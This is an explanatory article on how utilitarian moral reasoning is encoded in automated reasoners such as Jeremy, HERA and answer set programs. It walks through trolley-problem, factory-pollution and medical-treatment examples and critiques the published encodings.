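# Encoding utilitarian reasoning in automated reasoning systems, and how they handle conflicting values

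## Utilitarianism and the programs that reason with it

Utilitarianism is a family of moral theories in which an action's rightness depends on how much good it does for everyone it affects. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who gave the theory its classical form in the late eighteenth century, proposed judging an action by adding up pleasures and subtracting pains. This arithmetical form made the theory an early choice for researchers in machine ethics, who try to build computer systems that treat people in morally acceptable ways. Since the early 2000s, they have written versions of utilitarianism into automated reasoners, which are programs that derive conclusions from formal statements by fixed rules of inference or search. Such a program can work out which actions are permissible from a description of the available actions and their consequences.

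### What the theory consists of

Act utilitarianism, the simplest version of utilitarianism, holds that an action is right if no available alternative has better overall consequences for everyone affected. This definition contains four claims, and a programmer must specify something for each.

In utilitarianism, only the consequences of an action count. A lie or a broken promise matters only for its effects, so a program needs a description of the effects of every action, including doing nothing. Utilitarians judge those effects by welfare, meaning how well life goes for the people concerned. Bentham took welfare to be pleasure and the absence of pain, while other utilitarians count satisfied preferences, or goods such as health and friendship. A program represents welfare, however defined, with an outcome value, which is a number that someone has to choose for each result when encoding the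 problem.

Utilitarianism then adds everyone's welfare into one sum, counting a unit the same whoever receives it. Only the total matters, so an action that gives two people 5 units each ties with one that gives 11 to one of them and takes 1 from the other. Finally, an action is right if no available alternative has a higher total. If *w(p, a)* is the welfare that action *a* brings to person *p*, the total for the action is *W(a)* = Σ *w(p, a)* over all persons *p*, and *a* is right exactly when *W(a)* ≥ *W(b)* for every available action *b*. An action with good results is therefore wrong if a better one was available, and an action with terrible results is right if all the others were worse. A program's verdict thus depends on its list of alternatives, and if the programmer leaves an option off the list, the program may approve an action that is worse than the missing one.

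Rule utilitarianism holds that an action is right if it falls under a rule whose general adoption has the best consequences. It can disagree with act utilitarianism in a well-known case where killing one person would save five others. If the killing has no other effects, an act utilitarian judges it right because five lives outweigh one. A rule utilitarian can object that if people generally adopted a rule permitting such killings, fear would spread because anyone might be killed next. Critics reply that a rule utilitarian must either keep to a rule even when breaking it would do more good, which is odd for a theory based on doing good, or add exceptions until the rule recommends exactly what an act utilitarian would do. Rule utilitarianism also gives a programmer more to represent, namely the candidate rules, a way to tell which rule an action falls under, and an estimate of what the world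 would be like if everybody followed that rule.

### A standard for judging, and a calculation to perform

Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) lists seven circumstances that determine the value of a pleasure or pain: its intensity, its duration, its certainty, its nearness in time, the chance that more of the same kind will follow, the chance that none of the opposite kind will, and its extent, meaning the number of people it affects. To evaluate an act, one works out its good and bad tendency for each individual, adds these up, and takes the balance for the whole community.

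Bentham wrote that this process need not be "strictly pursued previously to every moral judgment". It was enough to keep it in view, though a judgement would be more exact the more closely it followed the process. Later philosophers built a position on this remark. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, calls it indirect utilitarianism and associates it with R. M. Hare and Peter Railton. They separate a criterion of rightness, which determines what makes an action right, from a decision procedure, which an agent uses to choose. A utilitarian who accepts this separation can keep promises out of habit, provided that the habit produces better results over the years than repeated hurried, error-prone calculations.

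A program that derives its verdicts from consequences has no upbringing or habits to rely on, so it can separate permissible actions from impermissible ones only by comparing their total utility. A programmer could calculate the totals beforehand and store the resulting rules, but a person would then have done the same calculation earlier.

Programs that reason with utilitarianism are meant to be what the philosopher James Moor calls explicit ethical agents. His *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, published in Philosophy Now, distinguishes implicit ethical agents, which react automatically in given situations, from explicit ones, which have general principles of conduct that they adjust or interpret to fit many kinds of situation. A cash machine that always pays out the right sum is an implicit agent, since its designers cared about honesty but nothing in the machine represents it. Moor also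 describes ethical impact agents, which are machines whose actions merely have ethical consequences, and full ethical agents, which would be something like adult human beings.

### Jeremy, the simplest case

In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) describe a very simple utilitarian program called Jeremy, which dates from the first years of the field. The contents page of an autumn 2005 symposium lists their paper on Jeremy, along with a paper on the Utilibot, a utilitarian mobile robot, and one on robots that follow a mechanised deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition (AAAI, 2005).

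Jeremy implements hedonistic act utilitarianism, which is act utilitarianism with pleasure as the measure of welfare. Rosenqvist (2020), in *Hedonistic Act Utilitarianism*, defines the theory by the balance of pleasure over pain: an act is right exactly when nothing else the agent could do would yield a larger balance, and this is also what makes it right. The user of Jeremy types in an action and the name of a person whom it affects. The user then picks one of five levels of pleasure, from "very pleasurable" to "very displeasurable", and one of three levels of likelihood, and does the same for every other person and every other action under consideration. Jeremy turns the levels of pleasure into 2, 1, 0, –1 and –2, and "very likely", "somewhat likely" and "not very likely" into 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. Its formula is:

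net pleasure of an action = Σ (pleasure × likelihood), over the people affected

The formula omits duration, which comes second on Bentham's list. A fuller formula would also multiply by duration, but Anderson and colleagues simplified the inputs, so a user who thinks duration matters has to include it in the estimate of pleasure.

Suppose that Anna has one free evening and can either visit her grandfather or go to a friend's party. She enters the following estimates.

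| Person | Visit | Party |
|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | –1 × 0.5 = –0.5 |
| Friend | –1 × 0.5 = –0.5 | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 |
| Anna | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 |
| **Total** | **1.6** | **1.3** |

Jeremy recommends the visit by a thin margin. If Anna rates her own enjoyment of the party as very likely instead of somewhat likely, her entry there rises to 1.6, the party's total becomes 1.9, and Jeremy recommends the party instead. If she then decides that her grandfather's disappointment is very likely too, the party's total falls to 1.6 and the two actions tie. Jeremy correctly reports both, since the theory makes equally good actions equally right. Duration could matter just as much. If the grandfather's pleasure lasted three days and everybody else's feelings one, a formula that included duration in days would raise the visit's total to 4.8, well above the party's in all three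 versions.

The coarse scale also stops at –2, so a ruined holiday and a death may enter the sum as the same number. A certain outcome counts for no more than a very likely one, and a one-in-a-million chance counts for as much as a one-in-five chance. This hardly matters when planning an evening out, but it would in a hospital.

Anderson and colleagues concluded that machines can follow the theory at least as well as people can, and perhaps better, given the same data. They argued that an ideal version of Jeremy would calculate strictly where people estimate, be impartial, and consider every possible action. The argument holds for the arithmetic, but in Jeremy itself the user supplies all the data. If the user underrates a stranger's pain or never thinks of the best option, the program will still add the figures correctly and impartially, but the figures will be biased or incomplete.

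### Programs that infer

Jeremy adds up consequences that somebody has already worked out. Most later systems derive the consequences themselves from general statements about actions and their effects, then compare them. These systems use several kinds of reasoners.

A logic program consists of facts and if-then rules, and running it derives what follows from them. Prolog is the classic language for this. In answer set programming, a more recent relative, a program called a solver computes the sets of facts that the rules support, known as answer sets. A program can have several answer sets, which is useful for representing choices. For example, the two rules "Anna visits if she does not go to the party" and "Anna goes to the party if she does not visit" yield one answer set in which she visits and another in which she goes to the party. A programmer can also add constraints, which forbid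 certain combinations of facts. A program may have no answer sets, for instance when its constraints exclude all of them.

A planner takes an initial situation, a goal, and a list of actions with their preconditions and effects, and searches for a plan. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the situation to the goal. Planners interest utilitarians because the thing to be judged is the whole plan, including harms done along the way.

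A theorem prover finds or checks proofs from stated axioms. Anderson and colleagues used one in MedEthEx, the medical adviser that succeeded Jeremy, to test whether one action is ethically preferable to another according to a principle the system had learned. The prover used resolution, which means it assumed the opposite of what it was trying to prove and looked for a contradiction. Other researchers have written whole ethical codes as axioms and used a prover to find out what each code would require of a machine.

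Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, argue that logic programs suit moral reasoning because people can read the rules. They hold that to justify trust, a machine must be able to explain its decisions as well as behave well, and that a chain of rules is already structured like an explanation. This is a real advantage over systems that nobody can inspect, but it is smaller for utilitarian programs than for others, because much of their moral content is in the values assigned to outcomes. For example, a rule can show that a broken leg is assigned –2 without showing why somebody chose that number.

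Dyoub and colleagues have a further argument, which concerns exceptions. Moral rules usually hold by default and give way in special circumstances, and classical logic handles this badly, because whatever follows from a set of premises still follows after one adds more. In a non-monotonic logic a new premise can remove a conclusion. Take a neighbour's ladder:

```
wrong(X) :- takes_property(X), not owner_agrees(X).
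takes_property(borrow_ladder).
```

The symbol `:-` stands for "if", and `not` means that the program may safely assume the statement to be false, as it may when nothing supports it. The first line therefore amounts to: taking someone's property is wrong unless there is reason to believe that the owner agrees. With only these two lines, the solver concludes that borrowing the ladder is wrong. Now the neighbour sends a message to go ahead, and the programmer adds a fact:

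```
owner_agrees(borrow_ladder).
```

The conclusion disappears, although nobody has deleted or altered a line.

Act utilitarianism has the same structure even without added exceptions. An action is right if no available alternative is better, and a programmer can write this as a default rule that an action is permissible unless some alternative is better. If the programmer then adds a better alternative to the description, the solver no longer concludes that the original action is permissible. The drawback is that the solver treats whatever the program leaves out as false, so a side effect that nobody wrote into the program contributes nothing to the total.

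### Conflicting values, uncertain outcomes, rival theories

Three difficulties recur throughout the field, and they are easy to confuse because a single case can involve all of them. Anderson and colleagues discuss a patient who refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. The drug would almost certainly cure an infection that will otherwise probably kill him. The health-care worker must decide whether to try again to change his mind or accept his decision as final.

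One difficulty is that values conflict. A value here is something people consider morally important, such as safety or property, that an action can promote or damage. In the patient's case, the conflict is between his life and his autonomy, meaning his control over his own body. A utilitarian program can consider both only if someone places them on one scale, and computation can't determine how much autonomy is worth a given chance of survival. Jeremy counts autonomy only to the extent that the patient finds being pressured unpleasant.

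There is also outcome uncertainty, or not knowing which consequences an action will have. The patient might recover without the drug, and a second conversation might or might not persuade him. The standard remedy is to calculate expected utility by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. This works only if someone can supply the probabilities. Jeremy uses a rough form of this method when it multiplies by likelihood.

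Moral uncertainty, by contrast, means not knowing which moral theory is correct, or how much weight each should get. In the case of the antibiotic, Anderson and colleagues hold that the worker should accept the refusal, because a competent adult has made a fully autonomous decision. They reach this answer without adding anything up, and a utilitarian who saw a fair chance of saving the man's life might well favour another attempt. The same disagreement led them away from hedonistic act utilitarianism, the theory behind Jeremy. They think an ethical theory for machines should be consistent, cover every dilemma, be practical to follow, and agree with the intuitions of expert ethicists. Hedonistic act utilitarianism does well on consistency and coverage, and in their view it can be made practical. But they report that most ethicists think it fails on intuition, because it can permit killing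 one person to save five. A convinced utilitarian would answer that we should give up the intuition instead. The two sides could agree on every consequence of the killing and on the value of every life, and still disagree about whether it was right.

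## Describing actions, causes and consequences

A programmer can describe the facts of a case separately from its ethics. The description covers what is true at the start, which actions are available, and what each action changes, but it contains no outcome values or words like "wrong". Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, argue for this separation because programmers can then apply several ethical theories to the same description and reuse each theory across many cases.

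Most examples in this field use the trolley problem, a family of thought experiments that goes back to a 1967 paper by the philosopher Philippa Foot. A runaway trolley is heading for five people. In the switch case, a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the bystander can stop it only by pushing a man off a bridge into its path, which kills him. Most people accept turning the trolley but reject pushing the man.

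### The situation calculus

The situation calculus is a logical language for describing how actions change what is true. John McCarthy introduced it in the 1960s, and Raymond Reiter later gave it the form most researchers now use. In Reiter's version, a situation is a history of actions. *S*₀ is the initial situation, and *do(a, s)* is the situation that results from doing action *a* in situation *s*. A fact that can change from one situation to another, such as the trolley's route, is called a fluent.

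For each action the programmer writes down its preconditions and its effects. The bystander can throw the switch only while the trolley is still approaching it, and throwing it diverts the trolley:

*Poss(throw, s)* ↔ *approaching(s)*

*diverted(do(throw, s))*

From these two axioms a theorem prover can show that the trolley is diverted after the throw. It can't show that the person on the side track is still standing there, because neither axiom mentions that person. This gap is known as the frame problem. The programmer could close it with a separate axiom for every action and every fluent that the action leaves alone, but 20 actions and 50 fluents might require nearly 1,000 of them. Reiter's solution needs only one axiom for each fluent:

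*diverted(do(a, s))* ↔ *a = throw* ∨ (*diverted(s)* ∧ *a ≠ reset*)

Under this axiom, the trolley is diverted after an action if and only if the action was throwing the switch, or the trolley was already diverted and the action was not resetting the switch. Because of the "only if", the axiom amounts to a complete list of the actions that can change this fluent. If the programmer later adds a second lever that also diverts the trolley, the axiom is false until somebody rewrites it.

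### The event calculus

Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced the event calculus in 1986. It uses a single line of time instead of branching histories. Events start and end fluents, and a fluent that no event has ended persists. In the version that Berreby and colleagues wrote for an answer set solver, two rules do most of this work:

```
holds(P,T+1) :- initiates(E,P,T).
holds(P,T+1) :- holds(P,T), not clipped(P,T), not nonInertial(P).
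```

A fluent is "clipped" when an event ends it. A non-inertial fluent lasts for only one time point, so it is suited to representing the position of a moving train. The calculus also distinguishes actions, which an agent must choose, from automatic events, which happen as soon as their preconditions hold. Throwing the switch is an action, while the train continuing to move and hitting someone are automatic events.

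In their switch case, one person is on section 3 of the side track. The agent throws the switch at time 0, and the train reaches section 0 of the side track at time 1 and section 3 at time 4. The crash there makes the fluent "the person is alive" false. For the crash to happen, the person must be on section 3 at time 4. The programmer stated only that he was there at time 0, so the program uses the second rule to derive that he is still there at time 4.

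Suppose the programmer adds that somebody shouts a warning at time 2 and the person steps off the track. This clips his earlier position, so the solver no longer concludes that he is on section 3 at time 4, or that the crash and the death occur. In classical logic, adding a fact never removes a conclusion, so a programmer who wants facts to persist by default needs either a non-monotonic rule, like the second one above, or an axiom like Reiter's that lists every possible change in advance.

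An ethics-free description can still contain mistakes about the world. In Berreby and colleagues' published solution to the switch case, the train moves forward along the main track at the same moment as the switch diverts it, so at time 1 it is on both tracks. No rule prevents a train from being in two places, but the error causes no problem here because the run along the side track takes priority at the next step.

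### Tracing a harm to an action

A program that can derive what happens may also have to derive who or what caused it. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues, 2022) criticises two common shortcuts. One is to write "one person dies" into the program as a direct effect of pulling the lever, which makes pulling it look like shooting someone. The other is to compare the world before and after the action and attribute every difference to the agent. If a hitman shoots the person on the side track before the trolley arrives, this method attributes the death to whoever pulled the lever. The paper recommends specifying only the lever's effect on the trolley, and deriving the deaths from the trolley's movement.

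They use a pollution case to test what counts as a cause. A village gets its drinking water from a river fed by a lake. Two factories discharge wastewater into the lake, one making internet-connected speakers and the other making life-saving medicines. The medicine factory normally cleans its wastewater, but its treatment plant has broken down. Either discharge alone is enough to pollute the lake beyond what the village's waterworks can handle. Both factories start production at the same time, and the village loses its drinking water.

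One method is to follow the chain of effects forward. For Berreby and colleagues, a fluent is a consequence of an event if the event occurred, the fluent is among its effects, and the fluent holds at the next moment. An event is a consequence of its preconditions, and these links join into chains. The method suits a case in which Suzy breaks a bottle with a rock while Billy stands ready to throw if she doesn't. Her throw leads to the broken bottle whether or not Billy is ready. Their calculus allows only one automatic event at a time, so it can't represent two simultaneous discharges. If that limit were lifted, chains would run from both factories to the dry taps.

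Under the but-for test, which lawyers use, an act caused a harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. The speaker factory and the medicine factory each discharged enough to cut off the water alone, so by this test neither factory caused the harm. That is hard to accept when the village has no water and nothing else has polluted the lake.

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a third method, the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the result, and the set would not have been enough without it. The speaker factory's launch belongs to one such set, and the medicine factory's launch and the breakdown of its treatment plant belong to another, so all three are causes.

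Changing the timing also makes the NESS test and the chain of effects give different results. Suppose the speaker factory starts first, and the medicine factory follows a few hours later, when the lake is already over the limit.

| Method | Both start together | Speaker factory starts first |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of effects | Both are causes | Both are causes |
| But-for test | Neither is a cause | Neither is a cause |
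| NESS test | Both are causes | Only the speaker factory is a cause |

The top right entry follows from applying the rules of Berreby and colleagues as they printed them, with a separate discharge event for each factory. The later discharge has "the lake is over the limit" among its effects, and the lake is indeed over the limit afterwards, so the rules count the discharge as a cause although it changed nothing. Sarmiento and colleagues avoid this with an extra condition in their own answer set program. Simplified, and with event-calculus names, their rule is:

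```
initiates(E,F,T) :- occurs(E,T), effect(E,F), not holds(F,T).
```

An event initiates a fluent only if the fluent was false before, because of the condition `not holds(F,T)`. The program then traces the harm back through the waterworks' failure and the discharge, and stops when it reaches an agent's choice. Sarmiento and colleagues prove that the program derives exactly the causal relations in their formal version of the NESS test. The proof covers worlds in which time is discrete and events have deterministic effects.

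The condition is simple to apply here partly because the program records only whether the lake is over the limit. In the story, the second discharge doubles the pollution. If that kept the taps dry for an extra month, the medicine factory would have caused that month, and a programmer would need more fluents to represent it.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of causation, the best known in computer science, handles cases like these by holding some facts fixed while changing others, even in combinations that could never occur. Sarmiento and colleagues reject it for that reason. They want to identify causes from facts alone and leave questions of blame for later. Whether a factory makes medicines or speakers may affect how we judge it, but not whether it polluted the lake.

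As described so far, none of the three methods covers the prevention of harm. When the bystander throws the switch, the five survive because a crash doesn't occur, and no chain of actual events leads to its absence. Berreby and colleagues add a rule that one event prevents a second if it removes something the second needed, everything else the second needed is in place, and the second doesn't occur. Sarmiento and colleagues leave prevention for future work.

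### The trolley in causal agency models

*The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) describes a simpler format. HERA is a software library that lets a robot judge the same situation by several ethical principles. Its causal agency models have no time steps. They consist of actions, consequences, the options open to the agent, the agent's intentions and a whole-number outcome value for each action and consequence. Each consequence also has an equation that defines exactly when it is true, much as Reiter's axiom does for a fluent, so persistence is not a separate problem. The equations and the outcome values are separate, so a programmer can change the values without changing the causal structure.

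In their switch case, *a*₁ is throwing the switch, *c*₁ is the death of the one and *c*₂ is the death of the five. The outcome values are –1 if *c*₁ occurs and +1 if it does not, and –5 if *c*₂ occurs and +5 if it does not. Counting survival as well as death doubles the gap between the options without changing their order.

Lindner and colleagues' notation extends easily to the footbridge case, which they do not model in this paper. In this extension, shown in the right-hand column below, *a*₁ is now pushing the man, and the five die unless the trolley kills him first.

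| | Switch | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| The one dies | *c*₁ := *a*₁ | *c*₁ := *a*₁ |
| The five die | *c*₂ := ¬*a*₁ | *c*₂ := ¬*c*₁ |
| Total if the agent acts | –1 + 5 = 4 | –1 + 5 = 4 |
| Total if the agent refrains | 1 – 5 = –4 | 1 – 5 = –4 |

HERA's utilitarian principle requires the highest total utility, so it permits throwing the switch and pushing the man, and forbids refraining in both cases. The two cases differ only in the second equation, and that difference does not affect the totals.

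The but-for test, which HERA uses, does distinguish the switch case from the footbridge case. If the agent acts but the one person survives, the five are still safe in the switch model, because their fate depends only on the switch. In the footbridge model the five die, so the man's death is a cause of their rescue. This matters for the doctrine of double effect, which can permit a harm as a side effect but not as a means.

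The result depends on how finely the programmer divides the events. If a new variable *h* stands for the trolley hitting the man, with *c*₁ := *h* and *c*₂ := ¬*h*, the collision saves the five and the man's death becomes a side effect. The totals are still 4 and –4. Berreby and colleagues avoid this problem by making the crash a single event that stops the trolley and kills the man.

HERA also inherits the but-for test's weakness when a harm has more than one sufficient cause. In another of Lindner and colleagues' cases, an overloaded boat will sink with everyone aboard unless the crew throws the biggest passenger into the sea. He would have drowned anyway, so their model does not count throwing him overboard as a cause of his death.

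### Prospective logic programs

Some earlier programs gave different answers to the two trolley cases, but needed more help from the programmer. In *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic* (2007), Pereira and Saptawijaya used prospective logic programs, which treat each possible decision as a hypothesis, derive what would follow from it, and choose among the results. A constraint first removes forbidden decisions, and a preference rule picks the best of the rest. The preference rule can be utilitarian, as in *The Potential of Logic Programming as a Computational Tool to Model Morality*, where Saptawijaya and Pereira give a rule that prefers the decision with the higher expected utility.

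These two lines come from their separate programs for the switch and the footbridge:

```
end(save_men,ni_kill(N)) <- redirect_train, kill(N).
end(save_men,i_kill(N)) <- human(X), stop_train(X), kill(N).
```

Here `i_kill` stands for an intentional killing and `ni_kill` for an unintentional one. Berreby and colleagues object that the programmer specifies the moral character of each act instead of having the program derive it. The conditions "a human stopped the train" and "somebody died" don't establish that the killing was intentional, and each new variant of the trolley problem needs its own program and labels. Their own model covers both the switch and the push in one description, and derives from the chain of events that the push uses a death as a means.

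The objection is valid for the labels, but the earlier programs derived more than labels. Pereira and Saptawijaya also included a scenario with a heavy rock beside the man on the footbridge. Their program could derive from general rules about heavy objects on tracks that pushing the rock would stop the trolley and kill nobody.

Their later work also answers much of the objection. Saptawijaya and Pereira (2015), in *Logic Programming Applied to Machine Ethics*, describe a system called QUALM, which can test counterfactually whether a harm is a means by checking whether the goal would have failed without it. If so, the harm was a means, and otherwise it was a side effect. They used this test to distinguish terror bombing from tactical bombing. The programmer no longer has to label the killing, because the system derives the label from the causal rules. *Counterfactuals, Logic Programming and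 Agent Morality*, also by Pereira and Saptawijaya, gives the method in detail and bases it on Pearl's causal models. But this is still a but-for test. If someone shoved both the man and the rock, and either alone would have stopped the trolley, the five would have survived without the man, so his death would count as a side effect.

### Whether a utilitarian needs causes

Sarmiento and colleagues consider it obvious that a theory that judges actions by their consequences needs an account of causation. An act utilitarian needs a model that predicts what will happen under each option, including any harms that end before the final state. It is less clear that the utilitarian also needs to know which event caused which.

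If each death in the hitman example counts as –1, throwing the switch gives a total of –1, because only the hitman's victim dies. Not throwing it gives –6, because the five die as well. Leaving out the hitman's victim changes the totals to 0 and –5. Throwing the switch is better by 5 either way, because a death that occurs under every option cancels out. Attributing the victim's death to the bystander would be unjust, but it would not change the utilitarian verdict.

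In the two-factory example, tracing causes can lead a utilitarian program to make the wrong choice. Suppose the village's loss of water counts as –10, the speakers as 2 and the medicines as 6. The total is –2 if both factories run, –8 if only the speaker factory runs, –4 if only the medicine factory runs, and 0 if neither runs. If the speaker factory will run regardless, the medicine factory should run too, since –2 is better than –8. But a program that counted only the effects each launch causes under the NESS test would give the medicine factory 6 – 10 = –4 for running and 0 for staying shut. It would keep the factory shut, and the patients would lose their medicines without the village getting any water back.

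Predicting outcomes one agent at a time can also lead to a worse outcome. If each factory assumes the other will run, each does better by running too, and they end up at –2 instead of 0. The NESS test correctly identifies both as causes of the harm, but a utilitarian program will find the better outcome only if it compares what the two factories could do together.

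## A complete encoding in answer set programming

A program that can derive the consequences of each option still needs a way to value them and a rule for turning those values into a verdict. In *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017) combined all three in one answer set program. They kept the event calculus for the facts and added eight ethical rules, five of which judge actions by their consequences, along with two ways of defining what is good. They tested the program on the case of a doctor who must choose between three dangerous treatments.

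### Four models

The program has four parts, which Berreby and colleagues call models. The action model describes the case in the event calculus. The solver uses it to derive a trace, which lists what happens and what is true at each time point. For example, if the doctor gives a treatment at time 0, the trace shows some patients recovering and others dying at time 1. The causal model links the events in the trace, connecting each recovery or death to the doctor's action.

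The ethical part of the encoding begins with the model of the good, which gives each event a number for how good or bad it is. The model of the right combines these numbers with the causal links to derive which actions are permissible under each ethical rule. "The right" here means right action, while rights such as the right to life belong to the model of the good.

The solver simulates each option separately, always from the same starting situation. The 2015 program followed only one course of events, so it could not support a rule that compares alternatives.

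With this division, Berreby and colleagues hoped to move the burden of moral reasoning from the programmer to the program. They partly succeeded. The solver works out the verdict, but a person still decides which things are good, how much each counts, and which actions fall under which moral rule.

### The weight of an event

The model of the good can use values or rights. If it uses a value such as helpfulness, an event is good when it displays the value, bad when it displays the opposite, and otherwise neither. If it uses a right, every event that involves people is either good or bad. In simplified form, the two rules are:

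```
bad(Event,Right)  :- involves_people(Event), violates(Event,Right).
good(Event,Right) :- involves_people(Event), not violates(Event,Right).
```

An event is bad if it violates the right, and good if the program contains no such violation. The full versions also record how many people the event involves. Berreby and colleagues base this on what the philosopher Robert Nozick called a utilitarianism of rights, which treats the absence of rights violations as the good to be maximised. The second line, which defines good events, is a strong reading of that idea because it counts leaving someone unharmed as a positive good.

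The program then calculates an outcome value for each event, which Berreby and colleagues call its weight:

weight of an event = Σ (people affected × group weight × value weight) over its good effects, minus the same sum over its bad effects

Suppose a doctor tells four patients a painful truth. The event displays honesty, which the programmer has given a weight of 3, and the opposite of tact, which has a weight of 1. With a group weight of 1, the event's weight is (4 × 1 × 3) – (4 × 1 × 1) = 8. If the programmer instead gives tact a weight of 4, the event's weight becomes 12 – 16 = –4, meaning that it does more harm than good.

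Group weights let some people count for more than others. Berreby and colleagues suggest, for example, that saving children might matter more than saving adults. A utilitarian who counts everyone's welfare equally would have to set every group weight to 1, as Berreby and colleagues do in the doctor's case.

An action's total is the sum of the weights of only the events that the causal model traces to it. For the medicine factory on the lake, this would again give –4 for running and 0 for staying shut, so it would again wrongly favor staying shut.

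### From weights to verdicts

Act utilitarianism takes two lines. With the variables renamed, they are:

```
imp(actUti,A) :- weightAct(A,N), weightAct(B,M), N<M.
per(actUti,A) :- act(A), not imp(actUti,A).
```

The first line makes an action impermissible if some other action has a higher total. The second makes every action permissible unless the solver derives that it is impermissible. Because the `not` is non-monotonic, as in the example of the borrowed ladder, adding an option can make a permissible action impermissible. If the program describes two treatments with totals of –5 and 5, the solver concludes that the one with 5 is permissible, but it no longer does once the programmer adds a third with a total of 20.

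Berreby and colleagues' code can permit more than one action, although they remark that a rule which compares options yields a unique permissible action. If two actions tie for the highest total, neither makes the other impermissible, so the solver permits both, as the theory requires.

All eight ethical rules permit an action by default, so a gap in the program tends to turn into a permission. The published rules give an action a total only if that total is among the numbers the programmer has declared. If the programmer declared only the numbers from 0 to 100, an action whose total should be –5 would get no total. The solver could then find no action better than it, and would permit it. A mismatched label can have the same effect. The program's version of the doctrine of double effect should forbid any action whose costs exceed its benefits, but the printed rules store that finding under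 the label `benCosts` and check for it under `benefitsCosts`, so the finding never leads to a prohibition. The published results do forbid such an action, so Berreby and colleagues presumably ran a version in which the labels matched.

Three of the other consequentialist rules are simple variations:

- Under benefits against costs, an action is impermissible if its total is below zero. The alternatives make no difference, so the rule may permit several actions or none.
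- Under the principle of least bad consequence, an action is impermissible if its worst single consequence is worse than the worst consequence of some other action. Good consequences can't compensate. The principle suits someone who expects bad luck.
- The mildest rule forbids only actions that have at least one bad consequence and no good ones.

Rule utilitarianism needs more. The programmer lists some moral rules and states which actions are instances of each. Slightly shortened, the code is:

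```
ruleCount(R,N)  :- instance(A,R), weightAct(A,N).
weightRule(R,N) :- rule(R), N = #sum[ruleCount(R,M) = M].
imp(ruleUti,A)  :- instance(A,R), weightRule(R,N), N<0.
```

The solver adds up the totals of all the actions that fall under a rule and forbids every one of those actions if the sum is negative. An action that falls under no rule is permissible by default, whatever its consequences.

The first line mistakenly records each total without its action, so two actions with the same total leave only one record. If two treatments under a rule each have a total of –5 and a third has 8, the sum should be –2 and the solver should forbid all three. Instead, it counts –5 only once, gets –5 + 8 = 3, and permits them.

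### The doctor's three treatments

The doctor can give 100 patients with a harrowing disease one of three experimental treatments, Alpha, Beta or Gamma. Each treatment cures some patients, kills others and leaves the rest as they were. Gamma cures 20 patients directly and another 30 through organ transplants from the 30 it kills.

Berreby and colleagues first made helpfulness the only value, with a weight of 1. Curing someone displays helpfulness, killing someone displays its opposite, and leaving someone unchanged does neither. They then replaced helpfulness with the right to life. Only killing violates that right, so unchanged patients now count as good, as cured ones do. The article gives the totals for helpfulness as net numbers of lives saved, and the totals for the right to life follow from the article's rules.

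| | Cured | Killed | Unchanged | Total for helpfulness | Total for the right to life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 | 15 – 20 = –5 | 15 + 65 – 20 = 60 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 | 30 – 25 = 5 | 30 + 45 – 25 = 50 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 | 50 – 30 = 20 | 50 + 20 – 30 = 40 |

The order of the treatments is reversed. An act utilitarian who values helpfulness may give only Gamma, and one who values respect for the right to life may give only Alpha, which kills more people than it cures. These are the treatments that each consequentialist rule permits:

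| Rule | Helpfulness | Right to life |
|---|---|---|
| No purely harmful actions | All three | All three |
| Least bad consequence | Alpha | Alpha |
| Benefits against costs | Beta and Gamma | All three |
| Act utilitarianism | Gamma | Alpha |
| Rule utilitarianism | All three | All three |

The principle of least bad consequence gives the same answer in both columns because it compares only the groups of deaths, with weights of –20, –25 and –30. Rule utilitarianism permits all three treatments because Berreby and colleagues put them under one rule, about giving uncertain cures. The rule's sum is –5 + 5 + 20 = 20 for helpfulness and 60 + 50 + 40 = 150 for the right to life.

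### What settles the verdict

The facts, causal links and utilitarian rule are the same in both columns. The verdict changed because the definition of the good changed, and a person chose that definition before the solver ran.

The definition also ignores cures, though this is hard to see in the code. Each patient counts as +1 for the right to life if the treatment doesn't kill them and –1 if it does, so the total for 100 patients is always 100 minus twice the number of deaths. If Gamma cured all 70 of its survivors instead of 50, it would still score 40. A doctor who accepted this definition would have no reason to prefer a treatment that cures patients to one that cures nobody but kills the same number.

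Such a doctor would do best to treat nobody. The published program omits this option, although a doctor with three lethal drugs would surely consider it. If the programmer added it, with 100 patients left unchanged, it would score 100 and the solver would forbid Alpha as well. For helpfulness, it would score 0, and Gamma would still rank first.

The program also encodes as a fact that giving Alpha to 100 patients cures 15 and kills 20, although the treatments are experimental and their rates uncertain. This has little effect on a utilitarian total if the rates are correct on average, because the total calculated from average numbers equals the average total. It matters more for the principle of least bad consequence. A single patient might die under any of the three treatments, so each has the same worst consequence and the principle should permit them all. The program permits only Alpha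 because it treats 20, 25 and 30 deaths as fixed results.

The rule-utilitarian code differs from the theory in a more basic way. Rule utilitarians look for the best rule, but the code forbids only rules with a negative sum, so a rule that does a little good passes even if another would do far more. Alpha, with a total of –5 for helpfulness, is permitted because the 25 points from Beta and Gamma outweigh its deficit. The code also does not estimate what would happen if doctors generally adopted the rule. It counts each listed treatment once, although doctors free to use any of the three might all choose the same one.

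To make the solver compare rules as it compares actions, a programmer would first have to specify which rules are alternatives to one another, such as two policies on untested drugs. Otherwise, the solver would compare every rule with every other and permit only actions under the rule with the highest sum. If "do not steal" scored higher than "keep your promises", the program would forbid keeping a promise. The programmer would then need a fair way to compare a rule that has many instances with one that has few.

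### What later encodings changed

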